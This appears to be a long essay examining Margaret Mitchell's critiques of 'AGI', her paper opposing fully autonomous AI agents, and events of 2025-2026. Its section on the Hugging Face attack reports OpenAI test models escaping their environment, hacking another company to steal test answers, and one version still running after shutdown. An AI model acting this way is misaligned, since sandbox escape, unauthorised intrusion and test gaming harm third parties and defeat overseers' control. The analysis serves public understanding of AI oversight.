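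Examining a model isn't enough to determine whether it meets the $100 billion threshold. The same model could meet it if OpenAI's sales grew and miss it if the company gave the model away. The reported wording is that systems "can generate" the profits, so a sufficiently optimistic forecast might be enough.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make a test that is easy for humans yet impossible for AI. Google DeepMind released a test of simple everyday questions in November 2026. None of the 18 models it covered answered correctly on every repeated attempt, but the best solved nearly every type of task at least once, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026). If GPT-6 Astra performs like the best of them, whether it comes close to Chollet's standard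 on this test depends on whether one success is enough to show that a task is possible for AI, or the model must answer reliably.

*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes an "Einstein Test" proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives the cutoff as 1901 and the target as Einstein's papers of 1905. Nearly every human would fail both versions. GPT-6 Astra can't take either, because its training data already contain the answers. Someone would have to train a new model on old texts, and the result would be better evidence about the training method than about GPT-6 Astra.

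Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, did a more formal version of this exercise using sources from 2024 and 2025. The paper tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on performance, which let the person making the claim choose the tasks. It failed under definitions based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the economic definitions gave no clear answer. One person did all the scoring, so the details may not hold up, but trying a few definitions on one model suggests that the general result is right.

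AGI can still be a meaningful term. Most of these definitions would include a system that did all cognitive work better than every human, and none includes a pocket calculator. They differ on the systems in between, which are the ones companies now sell.

### Attempts at a better definition

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tried to fix the problem in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance compared with skilled adults, and the other is generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches that level. The performance levels run from "emerging" through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman". The team modelled them on the standard levels for self-driving cars, so that each could have its own risks and safeguards.

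Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit this framework with separating disagreements that other accounts conflate. Even with this careful definition, two papers published within months of each other disagree about how it classifies the leading language models. Aguilera Briones says it places them at "Emerging AGI", the first level, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says it treats them as competent narrow AI and not as any level of genuine AGI. The disagreement probably arises because a model can be competent at some tasks but only emerging across the full range.

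*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, was the most ambitious reply. It starts from a complaint Mitchell could have made, that the term is "frustratingly nebulous" and "a constantly moving goalpost". Its 33 authors include Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported the pause letter. The paper defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses the range and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive skills, measured with tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give to people.

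The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
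| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

This answers several of the complaints about AGI. The goal is specific, one of the authors is an expert on human intelligence testing, and evaluators are told to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the profit threshold, pointing out that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

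The AGI score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues still depends on value judgments. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asked whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next deserves to be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%, with no change in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable, that their examples are specific to English, and that the total can mislead. They recommend reporting the whole profile, which is good advice, but ten separate scores aren't enough to determine when AGI has arrived.

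Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. In November 2026 he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Hassabis, at the same company, expects AGI on a similar timeline, within two to three years, but he means a more capable system that could do the work of Einstein.

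Other forecasts are further apart. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) compared the annual State of AI Report, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, with a panel of experts and forecasters whose median date was 2050. Under the panel's definition, AGI must beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. Some of the gap must come from the definitions and some from disagreement about the pace of progress, but nobody can say how much comes from each. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions every year, but it is hard to see how it will grade this one without a definition.

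### What Mitchell said in person

Mitchell was blunter in conversation than in the paper. Hendrix asked her about Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, who had told President Trump in January 2025 that AGI would arrive during his term. She replied that "AGI" does not have a very concrete meaning but works "as a narrative for people to prioritize their own interests". She had worked on technology to assist people, and she thought AGI was pushing that kind of work aside.

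She wanted policymakers to ask what a system should be useful for, and how its developers would have to show that it was. She also predicted that organisations would soon declare AGI achieved, because so much money had gone into it. In October 2026 the journalist 程 remarked in passing that the AGI of one of DeepMind's rivals had arrived the month before. The remark shows how loosely people had begun to use the word, though it carries much less weight than a company's formal declaration.

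Her co-authors didn't all share her tone. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found thoughtful.

In June 2025 Mitchell told the Financial Times that AGI was, for now, just "vibes and snake oil", adding that "the placebo effect works relatively well". In the same interview, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*, she warned of a "massive rift" between the people who profit from AI and the workers who lose income when their creative output goes into training data.

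Six months later she wrote *Generative AI hype distracts us from AI's more important breakthroughs* (2025) for MIT Technology Review. It opens with a 2022 concert at which Paul McCartney sang with John Lennon's voice and image, which engineers had separated from a recording of the pair's 1969 performance. Mitchell was moved by it, and she also called ChatGPT a major breakthrough. But she worried that excitement about generative AI draws attention from the advances most likely to improve or save people's lives. The essay returns to the distraction argument, but here enthusiasm is the distraction and the result is missed benefits.

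Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they promised in six months took between six and 18. These findings seriously weaken the case for dismissing AI's capabilities as hype. They do less to weaken Mitchell's point that nobody had clearly defined AGI. But "snake oil" suggests a product that doesn't work, and readers who took the phrase as a judgment on the technology would have been badly misled.

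### Two objections

A vague goal can still be a good one. Plenty of people joined AI companies because they wanted to build AGI, and those companies made the most capable systems in the world, so vagueness doesn't prevent technical progress. It's less clear whether the goal of AGI guided that progress, since a researcher's daily work usually has a more definite aim, such as getting a model to finish longer programming tasks. We also don't know what the same money and talent would have produced with other goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry bet heavily on expert systems, an earlier approach to AI. That history is a decent argument against putting everything into one approach, including the current one.

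*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) considers the same objection and replies that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its end goal. It argues that a useful goal should lead to clear subgoals and a way to measure progress. Like Mitchell, the paper rejects AGI as the goal, but it proposes a different single goal, while she prefers many.

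I suspect much of the disagreement goes away once you ask what the term "AGI" is for. Aguilera Briones notes that vagueness is tolerable for people who only need a shared vocabulary, but not for those who have to rule on whether AGI has arrived. The term is good enough for recruiting researchers but a bad one to put in a contract or a law.

The other objection, which seems to me correct, is that warnings about dangerous AI don't need the term AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens, "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids or financial systems, and "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without human input. Aguilera Briones also accepts that research on how systems behave and the risks they pose goes ahead without the label. The Center for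 AI Safety's statement on extinction didn't mention AGI, and the pause letter called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Someone could therefore agree with the whole position paper and still think AI might cause human extinction.

So Mitchell's argument about AGI lends little support to her argument about extinction risk. It does give safety researchers a reason to warn about specific capabilities, such as a particular model's ability to help design a virus, rather than forecast "AGI by 2028", which raises all the problems of defining AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar complaint from a more sceptical position. They argue that AGI isn't a threshold anyone can act on, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over the long term (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

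Replacing the term "AGI" won't settle the disagreement over what it means. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Sam Altman increasingly prefers to call OpenAI's goal "superintelligence", usually defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Applying that definition requires agreement on what counts as greatly exceeding human performance, when people haven't yet agreed on what counts as matching it.

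## 2025 and 2026: autonomous agents, the attack on Hugging Face and the renewed extinction debate

When companies began marketing "AI agents" in late 2024, the term was about as vague as "AGI". Some used it for a program that answers a single prompt, others for one that handles a customer's problem from start to finish. Mitchell's paper on AGI had not defined AGI, but she and three colleagues at Hugging Face defined an agent and asked developers not to build the most independent kind.

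### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defined AI agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". In a non-deterministic environment, such as the web, the same action can have different results. If a user asks for help writing a conference paper, for example, an agent might decide to find well-cited papers, search the internet and then draft an outline.

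They adapted a scale of five levels from earlier work:

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Chooses between paths the developer wrote | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the inputs for it | Which functions the program carries out |
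| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

A company could use AI with different levels of autonomy to handle its email. At the lowest level, a model summarises a message. A router sends the message to complaints or sales, and a model that can call tools fills in a refund form. A multi-step agent keeps working until the inbox is empty. A fully autonomous agent writes a new tool when none of its existing ones fits a request.

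Mitchell and her colleagues collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, news stories and research, and sorted the benefits and risks under fourteen values. For some values, they found that more autonomy increases both the benefits and the risks. An agent that needs less guidance can do more for a blind user, for example, but it can also replace an employee. For privacy, safety and security, they found that more autonomy simply increases the risk.

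Part of their explanation is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the job. It will complete a ten-step task correctly about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37%. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, so they may not notice when it goes wrong.

The other part concerns guardrails, the limits that people set in advance. At the first four levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get round that limit in a way nobody foresaw. Individually harmless steps can also combine into something harmful. Mitchell and her co-authors cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and it took people checking one warning system against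 another to find the error.

The paper lists ways things could go wrong but doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The missile story is also selective evidence, since it leaves out the occasions when people overruled a machine that was right. Still, the argument about guardrails doesn't depend on statistics, because if a system can create actions its developers never considered, they can't have tested those actions.

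### Agreement with safety researchers, for different reasons

Much of this could have come from the AI safety community. Mitchell and her colleagues ask for reliable ways to override agents and to verify that agents stay within their limits. They say that if anyone builds AGI, it should not have full autonomy. They also compare the danger that harmless steps could combine to cause harm with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips converts everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

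The comparison also shows where their reasons differ. The machine in the thought experiment does exactly what its goal requires, and would be more dangerous if it were more accurate. Mitchell and her colleagues worry mostly about agents that are inaccurate, inconsistent or unpredictable, and about people who hand over control to them. They also doubt that software has "genuine agency", because philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown that AI agents have any. Safety researchers mostly don't need to settle that question, since their argument concerns what a system does in pursuit of its goal, whether or not it has beliefs and desires.

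So the two groups would respond differently to an agent that almost never made errors. Mitchell's argument from accumulated mistakes would be much weaker, though her argument about guardrails would still apply. A safety researcher would want to know what the agent was trying to achieve.

Readers posted several objections on the Hugging Face page for *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, and a few of them are good. Readers had copied many of the objections from chatbots, and one reply said this proved the paper's point, because the criticism sounded plausible enough for someone to trust it.

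One objection is that "fully autonomous" is vague. On the paper's scale, an agent reaches the top level if it writes and runs new code, but elsewhere Mitchell and her co-authors say the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". A programming assistant that runs its own scripts inside a sealed environment meets the first definition but not the second. Under the first definition, they oppose a type of product that programmers already use every day. A developer using the second may find out that an agent is fully autonomous only when it gets out of the sealed environment.

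Another objection is that Mitchell and her co-authors underrate the benefits of full autonomy. They find no clear benefit in it, yet they also suggest that agents with more autonomy might find solutions to environmental problems that people would miss. In a disaster, waiting for a person to approve each step could lead to deaths.

Human oversight fails too, which is the objection I find hardest to answer. People get tired and can't follow thousands of fast decisions. They may also have reasons to let a system continue when they should stop it, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI the following year.

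### What the parrot metaphor still covers

In a March 2026 essay, Mitchell returned to "stochastic parrot", the phrase that had made her 2021 paper famous. The essay's title states that AI is not a stochastic parrot, by which she meant that the metaphor applies to language models and not to AI systems in general. The distinction fits her work on agents, which treats a language model as one part of a larger system that can plan and act.

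She still defends the metaphor for the models themselves. She notes that developers don't design models to play back whole documents, but that models do repeat shorter stretches of language that are probable continuations. She says the output looks human because people wrote the text the models learned from.

Mitchell warns mainly about anthropomorphism. People developed concepts such as thought and understanding to describe one another. When a machine's output feels human, they assume the process behind it is human too. She says the metaphor was meant to name this mistake, in which people conclude that a fluent model is intelligent because they associate fluent language with intelligence.

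Critics reply that "stochastic parrot" has become a label for at least seven different claims:

- a model only reproduces statistics about which words follow which;
- it lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning;
- its abilities are brittle and will fail on unfamiliar problems;
- it cannot revise its beliefs, because its weights are fixed after training;
- it cannot take responsibility for what it asserts;
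- it has no goals of its own;
- it lacks consciousness, or a soul.

These claims need very different evidence. The first is false of current models, which form internal representations that go well beyond a list of word frequencies. The claim about brittleness is testable, and it has looked weaker as models have improved. The claim about responsibility may well hold up, but it depends partly on what role society chooses to give AI. No experiment could refute the claim about a soul. Because these claims share a label, someone who loses the argument over one can move to another without noticing.

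Mitchell's warning is about how people reason, so most of the events of 2025 and 2026 don't undermine it. She is right that fluent text doesn't prove intelligence, but the weakness of that argument isn't evidence that models lack intelligence. Whether models reason is a separate question, and the way to investigate it is to test them on unfamiliar problems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with some of their usual safeguards loosened. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get hidden answers to the test.

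Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The known damage was limited to some credentials and internal datasets, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack with more than 17,000 recorded events.

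Mitchell doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the attack, even though it hit her own employer. The interpretations that follow are other people's.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, blame OpenAI's management. They trace 64 days of failures:

- On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet in ways the rules forbade, and did not shut them down.
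- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July there was a more serious alert. The company made partial fixes and resumed the work on 7 July.
- The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 10 and 13 July.
- OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July and shut down the research models on 23 July, but found one version still running on 29 July.

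On this account, the attack was a conventional failure of safeguards, and there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. Nguyen and colleagues also object to words such as "rogue" and "misaligned". They argue that starting an investigation with the model's behaviour lets OpenAI present the event as a new problem that nobody could have anticipated. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, similarly said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the companies' language shifted the blame from the experiment to the model.

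Casey Newton took the other view in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI had lost control of its models and hadn't noticed for several days. He argued that companies train models to achieve objectives, and that the models go to ever greater lengths to do so. He was impatient with people who responded by debating whether software can have intentions.

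In *Going rogue*, Olle Häggström criticised a cybersecurity professor for saying that the models hadn't gone rogue, since they never developed an agenda of their own. Häggström agreed with that description of events but thought it gave false comfort. He argued that the hypothetical paperclip maximizer doesn't change its goal either, and is dangerous because it pursues the goal it was given. In Scientific American's article, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research accepted "rogue" if it means behaviour far from what the developer intended. He said that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

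Both readings can be mostly right, as Newton himself says. OpenAI bears responsibility because it chose to continue after several warnings, but that doesn't make its models less dangerous, and nobody at the company chose to attack Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues are right that people's decisions produced the outcome, but those decisions don't explain why the models took that particular route. An investigator who wants to prevent the next attack needs to understand both the decisions and the models' behavior.

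People still disagree about whether ordinary care would be enough next time. The timeline gives some support to Nguyen and colleagues, because OpenAI had several chances to stop and didn't take them. But it should also worry them that the company attempted a repair in early July, judged it good enough to restart, and was proved wrong within days. That could be carelessness, or it could mean engineers can no longer predict what will contain such a system.

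Häggström points out that Anthropic admitted to three similar cases, the earliest in April, which makes it harder to blame a single badly run company. But two companies racing each other could easily have neglected the same precautions, so these cases don't settle the question either. A better test would be a well-isolated, closely monitored experiment with models this capable. If those models also got out, the negligence reading would be much harder to defend.

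Mitchell's 2025 paper had already described something close to both readings. It blamed the people who cede control and warned that agents might find ways around their guardrails. It put less emphasis on the possibility that people would carry on despite the warnings.

### The warnings of September

The attack was still under investigation in early September, when several people inside the AI industry began warning of an existential threat from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human oversight. Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, noted that such predictions were not new. Sam Altman had said shortly before co-founding OpenAI that AI could "lead to the end of the world".

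Timnit Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, called claims of existential risk overblown. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that AI executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Mitchell's agreement with Gebru in 2023 doesn't show that Mitchell shares all of these views.

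Altman's early warning is hard to explain as just advertising, since OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, though it could still have helped attract money and talent. Employees also have different incentives from executives. Nguyen and colleagues, who are critical of the industry's language, report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Those researchers had little to gain commercially from speaking up.

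Gebru's point about liability is stronger than her point about marketing, and it makes the distraction argument more precise. In 2023 the worry was that talk of extinction would use up lawmakers' attention. By autumn 2026 attention wasn't scarce, since a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were all investigating OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues worry instead that officials will wrongly focus on what the model wanted, making it easier for the company to avoid blame. Anyone could check this later by comparing the charges prosecutors bring with the failures on the timeline.

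Questions about self-interest now apply to Mitchell's employer as well. On 3 September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia profits from demand for almost every kind of AI. That is no reason to discount Mitchell's arguments, but people who dismiss safety warnings because of who pays the speaker would have to dismiss her arguments too.

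### Does the charge of hype need AI to be weak?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Because the proof was checked this way, confidence in it doesn't depend on how fluently Claude writes.

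The proof counts against Mitchell's "snake oil" remark, at least if people apply it to the technology. She made the remark about AGI and mentioned the placebo effect, which depends on the patient's belief. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on anyone's belief. The proof doesn't affect her objection that "AGI" lacks a clear meaning, because it doesn't settle which definition to use.

The 2023 complaint about the phrase "powerful digital minds" covers two claims, that AI systems are powerful and that they are minds. People who thought the systems were mostly show disputed the first, but it looks accurate after the attack on Hugging Face and the proof. The second is as contested as before, because even proving every theorem in number theory would not settle whether a model understands them as people do.

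The proof also creates a problem for Mitchell's case to the Senate for research on training data, an argument that has little to do with hype. She assumed that a model is most likely to do something dangerous if its data contain something similar. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one before November 2026. Her premise isn't simply false, since the model had plenty of related mathematics to learn from, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But "something similar" has to be defined very broadly to cover a result that had eluded mathematicians for over 160 years. Under a definition that broad, removing dangerous examples from the data offers much less protection than she hoped.

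Mitchell's argument that excitement about generative AI draws effort from more valuable work depends partly on what generative AI can do. The argument was easier to make when chatbots mostly wrote emails. Still, a theorem about prime numbers doesn't save lives, and she is comparing generative AI with work like medical research. To test her argument, someone would have to estimate what the same money would have achieved in medical research.

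Other parts of her criticism don't depend on AI being weak. A company can exploit the people who label its data, however good the resulting model is. It can also publish a claim that a model has some ability without checking whether the training data explain it. A biased system that becomes more useful will probably be used to make more decisions about more people.

The case made in the paper on agents depends on AI being capable, because an incompetent agent could not have broken into Hugging Face. Better models weaken the paper's argument about accumulating errors. At 99.99% accuracy per step, the agent in the earlier example would finish a hundred-step task correctly about 99% of the time. But better models make the argument about guardrails more urgent, since a more capable agent can find more ways around a limit. OpenAI's agents did damage in July because they were good at finding a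 way to the answers.
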